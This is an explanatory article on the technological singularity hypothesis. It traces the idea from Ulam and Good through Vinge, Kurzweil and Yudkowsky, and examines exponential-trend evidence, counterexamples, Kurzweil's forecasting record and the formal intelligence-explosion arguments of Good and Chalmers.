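# The technological singularity: would accelerating progress bring machine intelligence and human enhancement together?

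## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so quickly that it transforms human life within a short time. The singularity hypothesis is that technological progress will accelerate until such a period begins. Supporters differ on the cause, but most point to machine intelligence. They argue that once computers do intellectual work better than people, they can also design better computers, and the speed of human researchers no longer limits progress. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose books popularized the idea, expects the same technologies to enhance people as well, and predicts that people will merge with their machines around 2045.

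The singularity hypothesis predicts that machines will come to exceed human intelligence and that human beings will rise far above the present limits of human ability and lifespan. Joint arrival is the claim that both will happen within the same few years. Either could easily happen without the other. A computer might outperform every living scientist without any change to the scientists' own brains, or biologists might find a way to raise human intelligence in a century when AI research had stalled.

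### How the idea developed

The word "singularity", in this sense, goes back to Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann*, which recalls a conversation between the two mathematicians, who were friends, about the ever faster progress of technology. The acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam wrote this summary after von Neumann's death and did not say which of them had the thought. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines or give a date. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity. One sentence is not enough to tell whether the two men meant the term that strictly, but the image suits a breakdown of forecasting better than a quantity shooting upwards.

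Thinking machines had entered the discussion separately. In 1951, Alan Turing argued that they would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers working up from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, to a baby Newton. People could teach this last machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to advance faster from then on than it ever had, and he guessed that this would begin in 1978.

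In the same essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. If there was one, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women", who might then break through the machines' ceiling. So Good connected the two developments by treating human enhancement as a fallback for machine intelligence, but he gave no reason to expect them at the same time.

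Later writers mostly repeat a passage from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway, but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

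For Vinge, the singularity was the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, without which the world would get only a "glut of technical riches". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that will close soon. Vinge wrote science fiction, and he said that writers in the field who tried to extrapolate carefully were running into "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not write convincingly about minds better than their own. He listed four routes to such minds, two of which would enhance people, through computer interfaces or biology. His argument needs only one of the four to succeed.

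Kurzweil presents machine intelligence and human enhancement as parts of the same change rather than as alternatives. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He described this period as the culmination of a merger between human biology and technology, with no distinction left between human and machine. His article *Reinventing humanity* combines the merger of people with computers, a sudden explosion in machine intelligence, and rapid innovation in gene research and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules).

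By 2024, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil was using "singularity" to mean the merger itself, in which nanotechnology extends human brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. If a superhuman machine appeared in the 2030s while human bodies and brains stayed as they are, the singularity would have happened by Vinge's definition but not by Kurzweil's later one, which already requires machine intelligence and human enhancement to arrive together.

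### Three forms of the hypothesis

Vinge and Kurzweil both quote Ulam's sentence but interpret it differently. Vinge took it as a remark about ordinary progress that leaves out superhuman intellect. Kurzweil took it as an observation that progress is exponential, though "ever accelerating" progress need not be exponential. In a short 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, distinguished three schools of thought that share the name "singularity" and stated a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

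Yudkowsky associates one form of the hypothesis, accelerating change, with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology speeds up its own development, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and people who expect the next decades to resemble the last ones will underestimate how much will change. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones. If so, forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

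Good's idea, which Yudkowsky shared, concerns intelligence in particular. All technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that raises intelligence improves the ability that produced it. In the MIRI post, Yudkowsky gives the example of people with brain-computer interfaces (devices that record or stimulate brain activity and link it to a computer), who would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. An intelligence explosion could therefore, in principle, happen through human enhancement, but nearly all later discussion concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress starts to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

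The remaining form of the hypothesis is a limit to prediction. Yudkowsky calls it the "event horizon" and attributes it to Vinge. Its core claim is that a world with minds above the human level would differ from ours in kind, in ways that no list of new gadgets conveys. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. The argument for the strong claim is a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, a person would have to play at least as well as Deep Blue, and by the same reasoning nobody can foresee what a superhuman intelligence would do. "Absolutely" goes too far, since a spectator who could not predict any of Deep Blue's moves could still have bet sensibly on it to win. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that people may foresee that a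 better mind will achieve its aims without knowing how.

Yudkowsky's main observation was that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If AI passes the human level before then, the forecaster is predicting what smarter minds will do, which is impossible under the strong limit to prediction. The forecaster also assumes that those minds will improve chips at the same pace as human engineers did, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion.

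Kurzweil has a partial answer. He calls the singularity a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend so radical a shift "with our current level of intelligence", and a person can project how much computation a dollar will buy without knowing what future minds will think. This defends his forecasts of computing power better than his forecast of a merger. On his own schedule, AI exceeds the human level by the end of this decade and the merger comes around 2045, so for about fifteen years minds better than his would be doing much of the engineering. If progress still follows the earlier trend, it is hard to see what their superiority amounts to, and if it doesn't, there is little basis for the 2045 date.

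Whether the singularity has already begun, as several technology executives said in 2026, also depends on which of the three forms is meant. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July that it had, and described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. This is a claim of accelerating change, which could be true even if no machine designs its successors unaided and people can forecast as well as before.

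### Growth curves and feedback loops

In everyday speech, people call anything that grows fast "exponential". The mathematical meaning is narrower, and several arguments about the singularity depend on the difference. The quantities in this table all start at 1 and reach 2 after one step.

| Step | Linear: add 1 each time | Exponential: double each time | Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on |
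|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 |

The three kinds of growth differ in their percentage growth per step. In the linear column it falls from 100 percent in the first step to 10 percent in the tenth, and in the exponential column it stays at 100 percent. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising, and here it climbs from 100 percent to 1,000 percent. A super-exponential quantity eventually overtakes any exponential one, however fast the exponential one doubles. Kurzweil claims that some technologies show "double" exponential growth, a form of super-exponential growth in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

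Early on, an observer may not notice which curve applies. Kurzweil gives the example of lily pads that double in number every few days. Seven doublings before they cover a lake, they occupy less than 1 percent of it. The curves in the table are even harder to tell apart early on. Their values are the same after one step, and after two steps they are 3, 4 and 6, differences that measurement error could easily hide.

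Some super-exponential curves reach infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. Suppose a quantity doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on. It would double infinitely many times within two years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity because the function has no value there, just as division by zero has no result. No real quantity can grow this way, since something physical runs out first, so a model with singular growth can at best describe the period before that happens. Kurzweil does not rely on singular growth. In his account, growth rates stay finite, however steep the curve may look to people without enhancement.

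All the accelerating curves result from a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes one of its inputs. In a savings account with compound interest, for example, the interest joins the balance and then earns interest itself. At a constant interest rate, the balance grows exponentially and no faster. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops in AI, in which AI systems improve AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The loops run at different speeds because training a new model takes far less time than building a new chip factory.

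A loop can also die out. Suppose 100 improvements to an AI system each make 0.9 further improvements possible on average. The next round brings 90, the one after that 81, and the whole process yields about 1,000 improvements before it stops. If the average is 1.1 instead, the tenth round after the start brings about 259, and the numbers keep rising. Yudkowsky's strong claim in the MIRI post is that the average for intelligence is above 1, as it is for a mass of uranium when a chain reaction sustains itself. The fact that AI helps to build AI does not settle the matter, because it would be true whether the average was above or below 1.

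### Machine intelligence and human enhancement

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a superintelligence, since it must outperform the cleverest person at everything.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. He used "weakly superhuman" for a human-like mind that runs faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in some way that speed alone cannot supply. To illustrate the difference, he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast. A thousand years of its thoughts might never add up to one human insight. Even a weakly superhuman mind would be a formidable researcher when thinking is the bottleneck, but its speed would save less time when the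 work depends on something else, such as an experiment that takes a year to run.

Human enhancement means raising a person's abilities or lifespan above the normal healthy range. Restoring a lost function does not count, whatever the technology. A cochlear implant, for example, connects electronics to the nervous system by turning sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, but it is a restoration because it gives a deaf person some of the hearing that most people already have. The same memory-improving implant could be a restoration in a patient with dementia and an enhancement in a healthy student.

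The phone is harder to classify. With one, a person can retrieve almost any published fact and find a way through an unknown city, which nobody could do unaided. Vinge would probably have counted this as enhancement. He argued in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test, and that every improvement in access to information was in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. But if using a device is enough, machine intelligence and human enhancement arrive together by definition, because every advance in AI enhances whoever uses it. The claim that they arrive together has content only if enhancement means a change in the person that remains without the phone. A device wired permanently into the brain falls between the two cases. So do Kurzweil's virtual neurons in the cloud, which would depend on a network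 connection but would be part of the person's thinking rather than something to consult.

### The four premises of joint arrival

Kurzweil's conclusion requires four things to hold together:

1. Technology keeps progressing exponentially.
2. Machine intelligence speeds up its own improvement enough to matter.
3. No bottleneck stops the acceleration before it has transformed human life. A bottleneck is an input or a step that limits the whole process however much the other inputs grow.
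4. Human enhancement advances on the same timetable as machine intelligence.

Each added premise makes the whole argument less certain. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41 percent. The other forms of the hypothesis assume less. Good's argument, for example, works without a long exponential trend if a machine can design a better one and nothing blocks the sequence of improvements early on.

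A person can also accept exponential progress, strong feedback in machine intelligence and the absence of an early bottleneck, and still reject the claim that human enhancement will advance on the same timetable as machine intelligence. Good described such a world in the 1965 passage, where the intelligence explosion leaves "the intelligence of man" far behind, which is the opposite of a merger. Kurzweil relies on the shared timetable both for his date and for his assurance that people will cope with the transition, because he expects them to enhance their own cognition "quickly enough to adapt".

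The premises are also linked. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes Kurzweil as expecting people to build the decisive brain-computer interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". If he is right, success with machine intelligence makes success with human enhancement more likely, but machine intelligence comes first. Whether the two arrive together then depends on how long a superhuman AI would need to turn a design into working devices in many people's heads.

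## The claim that technology progresses exponentially

Kurzweil bases the first premise, exponential progress, on a generalization he calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so progress keeps accelerating. His books of 2005 and 2024 use the law to predict when human-level AI will arrive and when people will merge with machines. The law consists of a set of charts and an argument that the trends they show will continue, and is not a law of nature despite its name.

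### The law of accelerating returns

According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, any single technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly while engineers learn how to use it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Vacuum tubes followed this pattern, and when engineers could no longer make them much smaller or faster, transistors replaced them and started their own S-curve. Kurzweil claims that the next technology takes over in time, and that a chain of S-curves adds up to exponential or even faster growth.

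Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The machines span five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The amount of computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would then take over.

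Kurzweil argues that two feedback loops keep the chain of technologies going. Better computers help engineers design still better ones, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, shows in its equations that this loop alone gives ordinary exponential growth. Cheaper computing also attracts more spending, which raises the growth rate. These loops explain why engineers will search hard for the next technology, and with good tools, but they do not guarantee that a better technology exists or will be ready when the old one stalls. Kurzweil relies on the past record for that, which in computing amounts to four changeovers.

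He also applies the law to technological progress as a whole, and says that its rate doubles every decade. He therefore expected 100 years of progress at the 2001 rate within 25 years, and about 20,000 within a century. These figures follow from that doubling only if every year of a decade is counted at the rate reached by the decade's end. Ten years at double the 2001 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times make 100. If the rate rises smoothly, 25 years bring about 67 years of progress and a century about 15,000. A more serious problem is that there is no way to measure a "year of progress", whereas anyone can check how many calculations a dollar buys.

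### From the price of computing to 2029 and 2045

To link computing prices to AI, Kurzweil estimates how much computing a brain does. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. In the 2001 essay, he predicts that $1,000 will buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as ten billion brains do around 2049. He is not worried about errors in the estimate, because if the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years.

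Kurzweil accepts that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, so his date of 2029 also depends on a forecast about software. In the 2005 book, he expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail and turn the scans into an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means conversing so well that judges take it for a person. AI developers have instead trained large neural networks on text, images and computer code, and no one has a working model of a human brain. Kurzweil did foresee in 2001 that computers would learn by reading. If AGI arrives in 2029, cheap computing will have contributed a lot, but brain scanning will have contributed little.

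The 2045 date comes from extending the price curve. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil projects that by then $1,000 will buy as much computing as all human brains perform, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then do a billion times as much computing as the human race. In the 2024 book, he describes the outcome as a million-fold expansion of human intelligence, though *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as promising a billion-fold one. A million-fold increase takes 20 doublings and a billion-fold increase takes 30. There are 16 years between 2029 and 2045, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the doubling time.

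| Time to double | Growth from 2029 to 2045 |
|---|---|
| 6.4 months | 1 billion-fold |
| 9.6 months | 1 million-fold |
| 1 year | 66,000-fold |
| 2 years | 256-fold |
| 2.5 years | 84-fold |

If computing doubles every year from 2024, when the book came out, that is enough for a million-fold increase by 2045. If it doubles every two and a half years from 2029, the same increase takes until around 2079. The calculation also equates computing power with intelligence, so a person with access to a million times as much computing counts as a million times as intelligent.

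### Trends that support the law

Integrated circuits have lasted longer than Kurzweil forecast. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper against the singularity hypothesis. That is almost exactly 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every two years.

Computing per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil expected. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Between 2006 and 2021, their performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. By Kurzweil's 2001 formula, the doubling time should have fallen to about 11 months by 2025, when $1,000 in 2001 money would buy 50 million billion calculations per second. At its list price, Nvidia's top consumer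 card of that year delivered about 3 million billion for the same money at the lowest precision neural networks can use, and about 0.1 million billion at ordinary precision. That put the price of computing about four to nine years behind his curve. A delay of that size would matter little if the trend were still speeding up, but a doubling time of two and a half years suggests that it isn't.

Genome sequencing is Kurzweil's favourite example outside computing. In a talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation (2005), he recalled that skeptics of the fifteen-year Human Genome Project still felt vindicated in its tenth year, but that it finished on schedule. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $7 million in late 2007. A new generation of machines then brought the cost below $8,000 by early 2012, halving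 it about every five months. Over the next ten years it fell only to about $500, halving every two and a half to three years. This steep fall followed by a slowdown is what Kurzweil's theory predicts for a single technology. Whether the longer exponential trend continues depends on what replaces those machines.

For AI, the best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is about six doublings in 29 months. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024, so its growth was faster than exponential. In March 2026, METR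 corrected its method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 percent. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by the AI company Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a 20-hour horizon might get similar results to one with a 60-hour horizon. The chart therefore supports rapid growth up to early 2026, but it doesn't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

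The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, has risen in a straight line since it sped up in 2024, while METR's horizon kept doubling. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. A later update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The index and METR's horizon do not conflict, because whether progress is exponential depends on the unit used to measure it. The index has no natural zero, so a model that scores 160 is not "twice as capable" as one that scores 80, and steady gains in points can accompany a doubling in the length of tasks.

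By late 2026, specialists disagreed about whether AI progress had accelerated again. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes the dispute. The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR later examined Anthropic's internal capability index and concluded that progress at the company had sped up in late 2025, but not because training computation was growing faster. Anthropic's data are not public, so outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion.

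### Trends that levelled off

Aircraft speed once looked like a good example of the law. The record rose from about 75 kilometres per hour in 1909 to about 3,530 in 1976, doubling every 12 years, and jet engines took over when propellers reached their limit. The 1976 record for crewed jet aircraft still stands. Passengers now travel at about the speed of the first successful jet airliners in the late 1950s, and more slowly than on Concorde, which stopped flying in 2003. Rockets were faster but too expensive for ordinary travel, so the chain of S-curves ended because there were too few customers, even though higher speeds were physically possible.

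Life expectancy never grew exponentially. In the United States it rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 77 in 2000, mostly because fewer people died young, and has gained only about two years since. Drug development moved in the opposite direction to Moore's law. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. This happened while computers and sequencing machines, two of the industry's main tools, were improving exponentially.

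A trend can also hold for centuries and fail soon after someone publishes it. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The day was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the curve was more accurate than conventional population forecasts through the 1960s and 1970s, according to *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (Nautilus, 2026). Then growth slowed as birth rates fell, which no one could have predicted from the earlier figures. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an older case. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction, and he came to expect that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

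Kurzweil agrees that rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially only until they run out of food, but he argues that technology draws on almost unlimited resources, its own improving tools and human ingenuity. Physics does leave computing enormous room to improve. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second, about 112 doublings above Kurzweil's estimate for a brain. But aircraft stopped getting faster long before they reached a physical limit, and computing could also become too expensive to improve.

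Kurzweil's other answer concerns which technologies the law covers. In 2001 he wrote that it applies to all technology, though it can be measured most precisely in information technology. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004) he stated the yearly doubling for many kinds of "information-based technologies". If the law covers only these, aircraft and drugs are not counterexamples, but the law does not by itself predict human enhancement. Kurzweil fills this gap by arguing that biology is turning into an information technology, because researchers can now read and edit genes as they would a program. However, reading genes became about 180,000 times cheaper between 2001 and 2022 while the output of new medicines per dollar did not rise comparably, which counts against his argument. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected that brain researchers collect data exponentially faster, but their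 understanding grows at a much more ordinary pace.

### Charts of accelerating history

Kurzweil's longest charts go back billions of years and plot the gaps between major events, such as the first cells, the first humans, agriculture and the computer. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present. The weakness of such charts is that someone has to choose the events. People know recent history in more detail than the distant past, so a modern list may count inventions made decades apart as separate events but treat thousands of years of improvements to stone tools as one. The gaps would then appear to shrink even if the pace of change were constant.

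The physicist Theodore Modis collected lists of milestones from thirteen sources and merged them into 28 events, and Kurzweil used these data in the 2005 book. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from them. He assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, so a shorter gap between milestones means faster change. He then fits both an exponential curve and a logistic (S-shaped) curve. They match the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest point. But the exponential curve predicts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic curve predicts the next two around 2033 and 2078. Modis says that nothing comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy has happened in the last 25 years, and concludes that the pace of change has peaked.

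Modis's exponential curve is steeper than Kurzweil's law, however. The gaps between its forecast milestones roughly halve each time, so it reaches infinity around 2022. Kurzweil rejects this kind of singular growth. If the rate of change only doubles every decade, as Kurzweil claims, and the first new milestone still comes in 2009, there should have been about three by 2021. That is also more than Modis counts, but his count is open to dispute. If modern AI is a milestone on the scale of the Internet, then one has arrived years before the logistic curve forecast it. The data cannot show which curve is right, because deciding whether there has been a 29th milestone takes the same kind of judgement that produced the first 28.

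Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil thinks he and Modis disagree about when the curves level off. This concedes a lot, because two curves that fit the past equally well give no evidence about when that will happen. Kurzweil gave a fuller reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who asked whether he chose points to fit the curves he wanted. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil answered that the exponential trends become clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether Lanier really thought a calculator from 1901 offered better value than a computer from 2001. This is a good defence for computers, because anyone can add another machine to the chart, but it does not help with milestones. Even for computers, the comparison with 1901 shows only that performance rose, which would also be true if the trend were slowing down.

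### Faster computers and more useful ones

Even if computing per dollar keeps growing exponentially, the benefits may grow more slowly. The Global Priorities Institute cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Weather forecasters, for example, have gained about one day of useful range per decade while their computers became hundreds of times faster.

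How much this counts against Kurzweil again depends on the unit. In chess, the linear gains are in rating points, and a player with a 400-point lead can expect about ten times the weaker player's score. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting has no such conversion, because a farmer who can plan six days ahead instead of five has gained only one day. Kurzweil's million-fold figure for intelligence needs a unit in which "a million times more intelligent" would make sense, but he supplies only the computing power.

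In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) asked how cheaper computing affects the economy. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the price halves. With an elasticity of 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same as before. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more, and after ten such halvings they would spend 32 times as much, if the economy were large enough. With an elasticity of 0.5, their spending falls by 29 percent with each halving, and after ten it is one thirty-second of its original level.

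If the elasticity is low, computers become nearly free and do much the same things as before, while the rest of the economy continues at its old pace. If it is high, computing takes over one industry after another, and each starts to improve at the rate of Moore's law. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent around 1990, once the signals were digital. He called the situation a knife-edge because only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps the economy growing at its familiar rate of about 3 percent a year. He thought at the time that the elasticity was slightly above 1.

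In *Singularity draft review* (2005), Quiggin wrote that life outside the digital sector had changed little for most people. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time. By his account, the singularity's advocates reply that slow transport will stop mattering once people can assemble goods from atoms on the spot. That reply depends on a technology that still does not exist.

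Kurzweil's own theory depends on a high elasticity of demand. In the second of his feedback loops, growing budgets make computing improve ever faster, which works only if people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper. If demand rises too little to offset the price cuts, the industry's income shrinks and there is less money for finding the next technology.

Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, because he thought it already contained the analysis economists needed for AI. A second repost, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (November 2026), applied the question to tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Tokens are becoming much cheaper and demand for them is growing fast, but demand may not grow fast enough to pay for the new data centres. He thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such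 as programming and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged, but added that no one could tell for sure.

Some evidence from the same months points the other way. The newsletter article *Is Compute the New Oil?* (2026) reports that Amazon raised the hourly price of using an Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, from $5.19 in August to $5.97 in October. It also reports that four large technology companies increased their quarterly investment by 84 percent in a year. Old chips normally get cheaper, so demand must have been growing faster than supply. But much of that demand comes from AI companies that spend investors' money in the hope of gaining customers later, and Quiggin's elasticity concerns what those customers will eventually pay.

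### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Many of Kurzweil's dated forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2010 he assessed the forecasts for 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and gave himself a score of 86 percent. *Machines of Loving Grace* contrasts that score with much lower independent estimates. One came from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, who asked volunteers to rate the 1999 book's forecasts for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). They judged a little over 40 percent true or mostly true. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the forecasts for 2019, and the volunteers rated more than half of them false.

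Part of the gap arises because Kurzweil divided his text into 147 predictions and Armstrong divided it into 172, and because Kurzweil gave himself credit for some that came true a year or two late. The largest difference is probably in how each side read vague sentences. If a forecast says that people will use a certain device in 2009, a generous judge looks for a working example, while a strict one asks whether the device was common. Kurzweil knew what he had meant, which makes the generous reading seem natural, but the volunteers, like any other reader, had only the text. Even the volunteers' figure for 2009 is respectable, because many of the forecasts were specific and seemed unlikely in 1999.

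Kurzweil's forecasts about hardware have held up best. In 2001 he expected a supercomputer to match his estimate for the human brain by 2010, and the fastest machines did so in 2012. He also foresaw that by 2009 people would use computers the size of a tablet or smaller. He expected computers to be largely invisible by 2019 and to project images directly into the eye, but they still had ordinary screens. His forecasts about the human body were much less accurate. In his 1999 book he predicted that life expectancy would be over 100 years by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year.

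This record supports his date for AI more than his date for the merger. His forecast of AGI in 2029 is about what computers can do, and on that subject he has tended to be right or a few years early. The METR and Epoch trends also make the date look much less extravagant than it did in 1999. The merger he forecasts for 2045 also requires changes to human bodies, and he misjudged life expectancy in 2019 by more than twenty years.

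## The argument from self-improving machines to superintelligence

Supporters of the intelligence explosion argue that a machine skilled at design builds a better designer, which builds a better one still, until machines far exceed people. This argument is separate from the trend toward cheaper computing, which does not by itself produce such a machine. I. J. Good stated the argument in a few sentences, and later philosophers tried to supply what he had left out.

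### Good's argument in five steps

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that a "good enough" machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In 1965 he was more definite about what would be good enough. Written out, the later argument of Good has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine outperforms every person in all intellectual activities.
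2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to each of its successors, so there will be an intelligence explosion.

The gap is in step 5, which doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last. The second machine may be far ahead of the first, the third slightly ahead of the second, and the fourth hardly ahead at all. In the table, people start at 100 on some scale of intelligence and build the first machine, which then builds the second.

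| Generation | Every gain is 10 percent | Gains halve: 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 121.4 |

Intelligence grows without limit if the gains stay constant, but never passes 121.4 if they keep halving, even though every machine is better than the one that designed it.

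Intelligence can also grow without limit even if the gains shrink. If each generation's percentage gain is 10 divided by the generation's number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), intelligence eventually passes any level, but it takes about 620 generations to double. Even constant gains don't produce an explosion unless generations are short. At 10 percent each, a tenfold increase takes 25 generations, which is about two years if each takes a month and 50 years if each takes two years. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of a savings account at 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially without making its owner suddenly rich.

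### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into a form in which opponents can say which premise they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is a superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

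1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise is conditional on no "defeater" intervening. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could succeed without supporting a date like 2045.

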